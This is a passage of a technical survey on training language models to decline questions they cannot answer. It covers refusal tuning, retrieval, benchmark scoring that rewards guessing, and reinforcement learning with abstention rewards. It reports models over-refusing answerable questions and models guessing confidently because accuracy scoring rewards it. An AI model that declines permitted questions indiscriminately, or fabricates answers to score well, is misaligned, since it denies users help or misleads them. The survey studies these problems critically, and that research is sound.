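The fourth step leaves out confident errors, the hallucinations that are hardest to catch by other means. Read literally, the third step also discards any open-ended question that the model gets wrong in all ten attempts, because the question's score cannot fall below zero. These are the questions the model most clearly cannot answer, so discarding them may partly explain why CRaFT helped less on open-ended questions than on exam questions.

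The next table gives results for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Each cell shows the number of correct answers lost per wrong answer avoided, relative to the untuned model, with the percentages of correct and wrong answers in brackets. The model trained on MMLU was also tested on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and the model trained on TriviaQA was also tested on Natural Questions.

| Test set | Untuned: correct / wrong | Random declining | Instruction only | Refusal tuning | CRaFT |
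|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (in-domain) | 66.8 / 33.1 | 2.02 | 1.04 (50.0 / 17.0) | 0.25 (63.9 / 21.6) | 0.57 (53.3 / 9.6) |
| ARC-Challenge (out-of-domain) | 80.6 / 19.5 | 4.13 | 3.00 (65.3 / 14.4) | 0.36 (79.4 / 16.2) | 0.96 (74.1 / 12.7) |
| TriviaQA (in-domain) | 66.8 / 33.2 | 2.01 | 1.04 (53.9 / 20.8) | 1.07 (45.4 / 13.2) | 1.04 (43.5 / 10.9) |
| Natural Questions (out-of-domain) | 40.3 / 59.7 | 0.68 | 0.44 (31.1 / 38.6) | 0.68 (17.2 / 25.6) | 0.66 (19.0 / 27.5) |

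On the exam questions, refusal tuning lost far fewer correct answers than an instruction to decline did. But CRaFT, which Zhu and colleagues present as a way to reduce over-abstention, gave fewer correct answers than ordinary refusal tuning in three of these four tests, and in all four with a second model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Its advantage is that it gave fewer wrong answers.

To weigh the two, Zhu and colleagues use a "truthful helpfulness score". If the untuned model has correct and wrong shares $c_0$ and $w_0$, and the tuned one has $c$ and $w$, the score simplifies to

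$$\mathrm{THS} = c - w\,\frac{c_0}{w_0}.$$

The CRaFT paper's metric gives random declining a score of zero, which makes it a sensible summary. The paper argues that average precision (AP) fails here because it gives a model that answers half the questions correctly and declines the rest the same top mark as one that answers everything correctly. CRaFT scored higher than ordinary refusal tuning in all eight comparisons, with its largest gain on MMLU for LLaMA-3 (34.0 against 20.4).

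The score also rises when a model moves to a better cut-off without improving its separation. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, the MMLU results imply an AUROC of 0.67 for the instruction, 0.82 for ordinary refusal tuning and 0.84 for CRaFT. So refusal tuning improved separation considerably on these questions, and CRaFT then mostly made the model stricter.

The evidence is also stronger for one of the two causes than for the other. When Zhu and colleagues filtered by certainty alone, LLaMA-3 scored 12.8 on TriviaQA, below the 18.8 it scored with ordinary refusal tuning. When they filtered by the rehearsal alone, it scored 20.5, almost as high as the 21.5 it scored with the full method.

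### Knowledge or a style of question

Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill", meaning a general ability that carries over to new tasks. The rival explanation is that the tuned model has learned to decline questions that look hard, such as ones with obscure names or unusual wording, rather than questions that fall outside its knowledge.

Two of the experiments Zhang and colleagues offer for their claim are weak. In the first, they trained on a mixture of five datasets and tested on a sixth, HaluEval. R-Tuning raised the AP of LLaMA-13B from 75.7 to 80.4 and the AP of the smaller models by one or two points. But each HaluEval question comes with a passage, in a format similar to that of HotpotQA, one of the five training sets. In the second experiment, R-Tuning models declined 87% to 99% of questions with false premises, invented concepts or no known answer, while the untuned and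 ordinarily tuned models declined at most 35%. But these tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. Zhang and colleagues left out the 2,337 answerable questions in one of the datasets.

Another check by Zhang and colleagues supports the rival explanation. They had GPT-3.5-turbo answer each training question five times. In 13 of 15 combinations of dataset and model, its answers varied more on the questions that the smaller model had got wrong. They took this as confirmation that the uncertain set contains harder questions. But if a question is hard for both models, a refusal label on it need not teach anything specific to one model.

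The out-of-domain ParaRel results are better evidence for real self-knowledge. The original LLaMA-13B got 34% of those questions right overall, but 69% of the ones that the tuned version answered. The tuning data did not cover these subject areas, so the model could not have learned which of their topics to avoid. Some of the difference could still come from the tuned model refusing questions that are hard for any model. A cleaner test would train one model on refusal labels made from another model's mistakes and measure how much worse it does than a model trained on labels from its own.

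Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that the skill transfers only between closely similar datasets. Tuning on MMLU worked nearly as well on ARC-Challenge, another multiple-choice exam. When a model tuned on TriviaQA was tested on Natural Questions, its choices of which questions to decline were no better than random, and the plain instruction did better. Both sets contain short factual questions, so a model that had learned the limits of its own knowledge should have beaten chance on the second. Part of the loss came from fine-tuning itself, since training on TriviaQA without any refusal targets cut correct answers on Natural Questions from 40% to 21%.

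*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) tests transfer on mixtures of answerable and unanswerable questions, and reports over-abstention of 73% and 71% for R-Tuning on two out-of-domain sets. With the same base model and training data, the best version of a method that weights training examples by how well the model knows them reduced these rates to 20% and 17%. Indiscriminate declining therefore comes partly from how R-Tuning labels its data, and better labels can reduce it. On balanced tests, *Stick to What You Know* (2026) similarly found that the tuned model that refused most often caught the most unanswerable questions but had the lowest precision.

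The habit of declining can also depend on the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" where appropriate and half did not. Removing this instruction from all test prompts reduced accuracy on unanswerable questions to zero. The study used reinforcement learning, so the result may not carry over fully to the supervised tuning described here. The kind of error in the training data matters too. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that refusals learned from some kinds of hallucination transfer poorly to others.

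### Tuned models with retrieved passages

Many deployed systems search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the prompt. The model can then draw on both its own knowledge and the passages, but refusal labels made without passages reflect only its own knowledge. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a refusal-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B in this setting, using the version of R-Tuning whose targets are refusals.

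They labelled each question known or unknown based on repeated attempts to answer it without passages. They also tuned a second model on prompts containing only irrelevant passages, training it to answer known questions and refuse unknown ones. The last column of this table is derived from their refusal rates and precision.

| Passages in the prompt | Model | Known questions declined | Unknown questions declined |
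|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untuned | 0% | 5% |
| None | R-Tuning | 11% | 28% |
| None | Tuned with irrelevant passages | 4% | 17% |
| Ten irrelevant | Untuned | 36% | 37% |
| Ten irrelevant | R-Tuning | 68% | 76% |
| Ten irrelevant | Tuned with irrelevant passages | 27% | 58% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | Untuned | 0% | 0% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | R-Tuning | 7% | 7% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | Tuned with irrelevant passages | 17% | 29% |

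Given ten irrelevant passages, the untuned model declined over a third of the questions it could answer without them, and its declines no longer depended on what it knew. R-Tuning roughly doubled the decline rates on both the questions the model could answer and those it couldn't, so it made the model more willing to decline but barely better at telling the two apart. Tuning with irrelevant passages restored some of that ability, because the model had practised ignoring bad passages.

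That practice did harm when one passage contained the answer. The model should then answer every question. The untuned model did, and 86% of its responses were correct, compared with 83% for R-Tuning and 79% for the model tuned with irrelevant passages. Zhou and colleagues explain that the tuned models tend to decline questions they could not answer without passages, even when a passage contains the answer. R-Tuning also damaged the model's existing knowledge. Without passages, it answered 34% of the known questions wrongly, up from 22%.

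Zhou and colleagues also tuned models on prompts with relevant passages, always with an answer as the target. These models had almost no over-abstention because they almost never declined anything. A more useful remedy is to compare how uncertain the model is with and without the passages, and to decline only if neither its own knowledge nor the passages seem to support an answer. When the model tuned on irrelevant passages was given ten of them, this method produced 18% over-abstention and 73% overall accuracy, compared with 46% and 67% for a single cut-off on uncertainty. The method requires more computation because the system has to sample answers both with and without the passages.

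*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for systems with retrieval, tested the Trust-Align models, which were fine-tuned to decline whenever the retrieved documents do not state the answer. Correct abstention rose from 36% to 89% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 57% to 90% for the 7-billion-parameter model. But the two models attempted only 44% and 43% of the answerable questions, while every other configuration attempted at least 79%.

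The questions that the smaller model declined were not especially hard. Other configurations answered 66% of them correctly, compared with 69% of all answerable questions. The benchmark also accepts answers from a model's own memory, which the tuning had discouraged, so the models were partly following a different rule from the one being tested. Even so, a system that declines about as many easy questions as hard ones has mostly become more likely to decline, without getting much better at recognizing which questions it cannot answer.

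### How new facts erase abstention

The methods described so far train models to abstain when they do so too rarely. Many current chat models already decline questions about invented subjects because their developers trained them to. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *SEAT* that ordinary fine-tuning on new facts can remove this behaviour almost completely.

Researchers taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct facts that neither had seen, including details of invented contracts (the PISTOL dataset), profiles of invented authors (TOFU), and news from the first half of 2025. They then asked 187 questions about other made-up subjects, such as the rules of an imaginary sport. The original models responded that they did not know. After full fine-tuning, both models declined none of these questions, whichever facts they had learned. The original Llama, when asked whose death Kevin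 Farrell announced on April 21, 2025 (Pope Francis's), responded that it was not aware of any such announcement. After fine-tuning on the unrelated contracts, it answered "the death of a 14-year-old boy".

Shen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning moves the model's internal activations further than learning the new facts requires. Before fine-tuning, known and invented subjects formed separate clusters in the residual stream, and afterwards they overlapped. If $\mathrm{EA}$ is the model's average tendency to abstain on questions it should decline, and $h_\theta(Q)$ is its final activation for question $Q$ with weights $\theta$, they derive

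$$|\mathrm{EA}(\theta) - \mathrm{EA}(\theta_0)| \le L\,\lVert W\rVert\;\mathbb{E}_Q\,\lVert h_\theta(Q) - h_{\theta_0}(Q)\rVert,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights, $W$ is the matrix that converts activations into token scores, and $L$ limits how fast the abstention tendency can change with those scores. The inequality means that abstention can't change much unless the activations move. It does not mean that movement always destroys abstention, so limiting the movement is a safeguard and not a proven cure.

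Their method, SEAT, limits it in two ways. It freezes a randomly chosen 80% of the weights, which leaves fewer ways for the activations to move. It also copies each training example with an invented name in place of the subject, and penalizes the model for responding to the copy differently from the original model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{tuned}}\big).$$

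The first term rewards learning the new facts. The second, the KL divergence, measures how much the two models' word predictions differ on the copies, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. This discourages a model that learns a fact about one invented company from making up similar facts about another.

Human judges rated whether each reply admitted ignorance in a way that fitted the question. They approved 95% to 100% of the SEAT models' replies to the 187 questions, and the models still reproduced the new facts almost perfectly. The strongest alternative, which mixed examples of declining into the training data, scored 49% to 81%. For Llama trained on the contracts, freezing weights alone scored 81% and the invented-name copies alone scored 63%, compared with 95% for both together.

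R-Tuning declined 0% to 19% of the questions, but this was a poor test of it. The version that Shen and colleagues describe puts a tag after the answer, so it always answers first. The original model also knew almost none of the training facts, so nearly every example would have carried the same "unsure" tag, leaving almost no "sure" examples for contrast. Still, the main version of R-Tuning carries a risk, because it teaches the correct answers to questions the model doesn't know, and that kind of training eliminated abstention in this comparison.

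Abstaining does not appear to make SEAT-tuned models answer fewer questions correctly. The tuned models recalled 99% of a set of well-known facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, and the Llama model's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 51% to 58%. But the abstention tests used invented subjects, so it is unclear whether SEAT also preserves abstention on real subjects that the model only half remembers.

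## Scoring rules that reward guessing

Almost every method described so far gives up some correct answers to avoid wrong ones. Most leaderboards rank models by the share of questions they answer correctly, so a model that has learned to decline tends to rank below the original.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that hallucinations originate in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They argue that hallucinations persist through later training, even though developers know several ways to reduce them, because benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, use this kind of scoring. The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and expands a 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the paper's four authors worked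 at OpenAI.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining. A model that does not know someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point if it guesses a date, and no chance if it says "I don't know". Over 10,000 such questions, guessing earns about 27 points and produces about 9,973 false birthdays.

The proof for the general case starts from a question with a finite list of possible answers, one of which the grader will accept. However unsure the model is, at least one answer on the list must have a probability above zero of being the accepted one. Giving that answer has an expected score above zero, while declining scores zero, so declining is never the best choice.

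OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, compares two smaller OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI researchers introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality* (2024). The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

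### How a penalty sets the cut-off

A test can discourage guessing by subtracting $L$ points for each wrong answer, with one point for a correct answer and zero for declining. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected score of $p - (1-p)L$. This is above zero, and so better than declining, when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t.$$

With no penalty, the cut-off $t$ is zero, so the model should always answer. A penalty of 1 gives a cut-off of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%.

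A test can instead give wrong answers zero and award $t$ points for declining. If declining earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, the same threshold as with a 3-point penalty for wrong answers. Subtracting $t$ from every score and dividing by $1-t$ converts these scores to the penalty version, so both versions rank models identically.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator.

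The next table applies four penalties to the 1,000-question example from the first section, in which a model that always answers gets 600 right and 400 wrong.

| Penalty | Cut-off | Always answer | Decline 60% at random | Method A | Method B | Decline everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 600 | 240 | 420 | 540 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 200 | 80 | 260 | 380 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −600 | −240 | −60 | 60 | 0 |
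| 9 | 90% | −3,000 | −1,200 | −1,020 | −900 | 0 |

Under accuracy scoring, the model that always answers scores highest. If wrong answers are penalized, a method that declines some questions beats it once the penalty exceeds the number of correct answers the method loses per wrong answer it avoids. Method A loses 180 correct answers to avoid 240 wrong ones, so its threshold is 180/240, or 0.75. The threshold is 0.25 for method B and 1.5 for declining at random, so with a penalty of 1, both methods beat always answering but declining at random does worse. On OpenAI's figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini overtakes o4-mini at a penalty of only 0.04.

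A model scores above zero only if the share of its answers that are correct exceeds the cut-off. Method A gets 72% of its answers right and method B 77%, so only B scores above zero at a penalty of 3. At a penalty of 9, declining everything scores higher than any method in the table, partly because the methods keep the same cut-off for every penalty. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, a model that separates questions as well as method B but answers only the 217 or so in which it has the highest confidence would score about 110 at a penalty of 9. A model can adjust this way only if it is given the penalty.

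### Why pretraining produces errors

Scoring can explain why models keep guessing, but models already make up facts after pretraining alone. Kalai and colleagues show that a model will write false statements when it cannot tell them from true ones. They treat any language model as a classifier that counts a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability, and they define its error rate on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors. They prove that the share of errors in what the model writes is at least about twice this error rate.

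A model learns to recognise misspellings because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model has no basis for preferring one date to another.

The share of facts missing from the training text is hard to measure directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates it from the share that occur exactly once. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a body of text concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Then about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people the model has never read about. A model that imitates its training text will give birthdays for them too, and nearly all will be wrong. The share of facts seen only once therefore determines a minimum error rate, here about 20%. In the proof, even a model that memorises everything it has read makes this many errors, because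 they concern facts it never saw. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had an earlier version of the result, which left out questions and the option of declining.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors.
- Each answer is random and unrelated to the others, with only one way to write it and many ways to get it wrong.
- The questions come from the same distribution as the training examples.
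- The model is calibrated, which here means that it gives high probabilities about as often as the training text warrants.

The first assumption favors the model, since errors in the text would probably add to its mistakes. The theorem also subtracts a correction that shrinks as the training set grows. By its formula, the correction is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and under 2 for a hundred million, so the floor is of little use for small training sets.

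Calibration is the most important assumption for chatbots. Pretraining pushes a model towards it, because a badly calibrated model could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can make calibration worse. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors but would be very badly calibrated. The error floor therefore applies to pretrained models, and OpenAI's post states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

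Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the lower bound. The theorem allows for such replies, but how often they occur does not depend on what the model has learned. Refusal-aware tuning instead uses them as the answers to questions the model got wrong.

The share of facts seen once does not explain every error. Models have often invented references, even though books and articles usually appear in many places, such as publishers' pages and other works' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

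### What the main benchmarks reward

Nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in mid-2025 gave essentially no credit for declining to answer. The ten came from four prominent leaderboards and included multiple-choice exams such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA, competition mathematics, the programming test SWE-bench and the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam.

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. A reply that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a wrong answer may still score higher than an honest "I don't know". Language models used as judges also sometimes accept long wrong answers.

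Humanity's Last Exam also asks models how confident they are and reports how far their stated confidence departs from their accuracy. This is useful, but it does not replace a penalty for wrong answers, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

The sample is small and weighted towards tests of reasoning and coding, where declining is rarely a sensible response. The leaderboards' owners also run tests that reward declining. One, on social bias, has many questions whose correct answer is that the text does not give enough information. Such tests get less attention than the headline rankings, which is what Kalai and colleagues object to.

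### A consistency check under different scores

To see how scoring affects the choice of a method, Kalai and colleagues tested a check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. The user gets the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" if they don't. The check uses three model calls per question instead of one. Like any check for disagreement between attempts, it misses a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

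They ran it on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The table's shares of correct, wrong and declined questions are calculated from the scores they report, so the shares have some rounding error.

| Model | Correct / wrong / declined | With the check | Correct answers lost per wrong one avoided | Same, declining at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
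| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, and withheld only a fraction of the correct answers that random declining would have. It still lowered all four models' accuracy scores. The check can only withhold answers, so a model loses a point for each correct answer withheld and gains nothing for each wrong one. A developer who chose methods by accuracy would reject it.

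### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state their scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. They repeated the experiment with instructions that set a cut-off of 0, 50%, 75% or 90%, and described the rule as a reward for declining. The next table gives the average score per question for the first two cut-offs, which correspond to penalties of 0 and 1. Each cell lists the score for the model alone, then the score for the model with the check.

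| Model | Penalty 0, unstated | Penalty 1, unstated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. But the check already helped at a penalty of 1 when the models did not know about the penalty, so most of the reversal comes from the penalty itself. The gains in the column for a stated penalty of 0 come from a different procedure, because withholding answers can never help there. The model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed.

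Stating the rule changed how the models behaved. Without the check, Grok 4's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 once it was told about the penalty. In all cases but one, the models declined more questions as the stated cut-off rose. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions by default, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess.

The models still did not decline often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining everything. When told to answer only if they were more than 75% likely to be right, they were right on less than 75% of the questions they answered, and they also fell short of 90% when that was the cut-off. This fits the finding of *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* and *Honesty over Accuracy* that numerical penalties have little effect, although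 these four models responded somewhat more than those papers found.

SimpleQA may exaggerate the shortfall. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, the original questions were ones that GPT-4 found difficult, and Google later corrected the answer key in a revised version. Errors in the key lower scores far more when the penalty for wrong answers is heavy. If 3% of the recorded answers were wrong, a model that knew everything would score 0.97 on accuracy but 0.70 with a penalty of 9. That error rate would not explain negative scores at a penalty of 3, which require more than a quarter of a model's answers to be wrong.

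Kalai and colleagues also reran OpenAI's comparison of two small models:

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models knew that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate one. It had trailed earlier because it declined so many questions. The two rows for GPT-5-mini also show how well it chooses what to decline. By default, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. When it also answered nearly all the rest, it got only about 9% of those right. Declining therefore lost it about one correct answer for every ten wrong answers it avoided, while declining at random would have lost almost three.

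### A leaderboard that subtracts wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a test called *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) that scores wrong answers below abstentions. The researchers used an automated system based on GPT-5 to write its 6,000 hard questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

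They also report a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. Nobody labels the questions as known or unknown beforehand, so a wrong answer about a fact the model usually recalls also counts as a hallucination.

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, with 36% accuracy. Grok 4 and GPT-5 with high reasoning were both more accurate, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. GPT-5's figures imply a score of about −10. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had scored 13, mainly because it was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4. Its score and accuracy imply a hallucination rate above 80%, so a model can lead this ranking while answering most of the questions it should have declined.

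A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty to 0.5, which would raise GPT-5's score to about 14. The most cautious model tested still attempted 42% of the questions.

The separate rankings for accuracy and hallucination rate have had different leaders since. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. By June, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declines nearly every question on a test this hard. OpenAI's post argues that a small model can find it easier to know its limits, since a model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it can answer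 each one. That may be true of MiniCPM5-1B, but a hallucination rate cannot distinguish a model that knows its limits from one that declines indiscriminately. Artificial Analysis has since introduced version 1.1 of the test with a "net score", so newer figures may not be comparable with these.

The company has also added AA-Omniscience to its general ranking of models, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where it is one of ten tests in version 4.2, alongside Humanity's Last Exam. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, a penalty for wrong answers inside a headline score, though the other nine tests dilute the penalty.

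### How much scoring explains

There are good reasons to doubt that scoring is the main cause of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues measured how a method's score changes with the scoring rule, but did not test whether developers adopt or reject methods because of those scores. Developers have shipped cautious models despite accuracy rankings. GPT-5-mini declines to answer more than half of SimpleQA questions by default, and at the launch of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates. OpenAI acknowledges in its own post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

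Other causes of guessing don't involve scoring. Zhang and colleagues blamed training examples in which every question is answered, and Shen and colleagues studied fine-tuning on new facts. The direct evidence that rewards have an effect is weaker. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the training stage that rewarded verifiable answers barely reduced how often the model declined to answer.

The scoring rule alone also has trouble explaining how the models responded to stated penalties. If models guessed only because they expected no penalty, announcing one should have fixed the problem, yet all four still answered too often. Kalai and colleagues could reply that models trained and selected on accuracy keep guessing out of habit. Their experiment cannot show whether a model misjudges its chance of being right or judges it well and answers anyway. The consistency check suggests some of each. It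 raised every model's score even when the penalty had been stated, so each model's answers contained information about its reliability that it had not used.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people who use chatbots rarely say how serious a mistake would be. A model could learn to follow a stated cut-off perfectly and still guess in an ordinary conversation, where it has to judge this from the context.

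Accuracy scoring can still do harm, because when developers do choose between versions of a model by accuracy, it favours the version that guesses. A small penalty for wrong answers is often enough to reverse the choice. Adding that penalty to the training reward, and changing nothing else, is an easier way to test whether scoring shapes behaviour as strongly as Kalai and colleagues believe.

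## Reinforcement learning that rewards abstention

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, an automatic checker applies a scoring rule to them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. Developers use it widely for mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. Unlike refusal-aware tuning, it doesn't require anyone to label questions as known or unknown beforehand, because the model's own attempts show what it can answer at that point in training.

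Most of the work on abstention uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). One round of it has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often eight, with some randomness.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an "advantage", which measures how far the answer is above or below the group's average.
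4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely, within limits on how far one update can move the model.

If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar r$ the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

An answer's advantage therefore depends on the other answers in its group. If all eight answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, so each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

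### How ordinary reinforcement learning removes abstention

The usual reward gives one value to a correct answer and a lower one to everything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. If a group of eight attempts at the same question contains one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven have −0.38 each. If no attempt is correct, every advantage is zero. An abstention therefore never has a positive advantage, and it has a negative one whenever another attempt in the group is correct.

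*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) named the resulting loss of abstention the "hallucination tax". In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured it on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained on 19,200 items from Natural Questions. After training with a binary reward, the share of that dataset's test questions that Qwen declined fell from 32.5% to zero. Its correct answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0% and its wrong ones from 44.5% to 63.0%. It also stopped declining questions from TriviaQA and BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, although it had trained on neither.

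Llama declined only 6.0% of Natural Questions before training, and its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7% because training led it to answer more questions correctly. The same reward can therefore reduce errors in a model that rarely declines and increase them in one that often does.

### A third reward value

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a correct answer with 1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. This favours answering only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. GRPO roughly applies the same rule. When wrong answers outnumber correct ones, the group's average reward is below zero, so an abstention has a positive advantage. Wei and colleagues say that any group with a correct answer discourages abstention, but in a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, each abstention gets an advantage of +0.71.

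They trained the same two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions designed for systems that retrieve passages, and tested them on CRAG and three other datasets. Their "truthfulness score" is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so a model that declines every question scores zero. Their "hallucination rate" is the percentage answered wrongly. Each cell below gives the truthfulness score, with the correct and wrong percentages in brackets.

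| Passages | Model | Training | CRAG | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Qwen | None | −17.4 (30.6 / 48.1) | −32.4 (27.7 / 60.1) | −36.0 (24.6 / 60.7) | −68.8 (7.9 / 76.7) |
| No | Qwen | Two-valued | −29.2 (35.3 / 64.5) | −35.9 (31.9 / 67.8) | −31.2 (34.1 / 65.3) | −71.7 (13.2 / 84.8) |
| No | Qwen | Three-valued | 16.2 (24.9 / 8.7) | −1.6 (23.5 / 25.0) | 9.8 (22.5 / 12.7) | −1.7 (3.6 / 5.3) |
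| No | Llama | None | −4.4 (40.1 / 44.5) | −5.2 (43.9 / 49.2) | −19.9 (34.0 / 53.9) | −54.2 (10.5 / 64.7) |
| No | Llama | Two-valued | −14.5 (42.8 / 57.2) | −5.3 (47.4 / 52.6) | −19.6 (40.2 / 59.8) | −67.2 (16.4 / 83.6) |
| No | Llama | Three-valued | 22.4 (38.7 / 16.3) | 12.9 (43.8 / 30.9) | 14.3 (33.2 / 18.9) | −7.7 (8.2 / 16.0) |
| Yes | Qwen | None | 10.6 (49.0 / 38.4) | 9.0 (50.1 / 41.1) | 0.2 (43.8 / 43.6) | −51.3 (11.5 / 62.8) |
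| Yes | Qwen | Two-valued | 8.4 (53.7 / 45.3) | 11.8 (55.7 / 43.9) | 20.1 (59.2 / 39.1) | −49.4 (22.8 / 72.2) |
| Yes | Qwen | Three-valued | 33.1 (50.4 / 17.3) | 26.4 (47.6 / 21.2) | 33.3 (43.9 / 10.7) | −0.6 (8.4 / 9.0) |
| Yes | Llama | None | 5.3 (48.8 / 43.5) | −5.8 (44.9 / 50.7) | −4.4 (44.6 / 49.0) | −60.5 (12.5 / 73.0) |
| Yes | Llama | Two-valued | 20.8 (60.3 / 39.5) | 19.0 (59.5 / 40.5) | 25.9 (62.9 / 37.0) | −47.6 (26.1 / 73.7) |
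| Yes | Llama | Three-valued | 37.2 (56.6 / 19.4) | 28.8 (53.7 / 24.9) | 37.4 (52.3 / 14.9) | −0.9 (15.0 / 15.9) |

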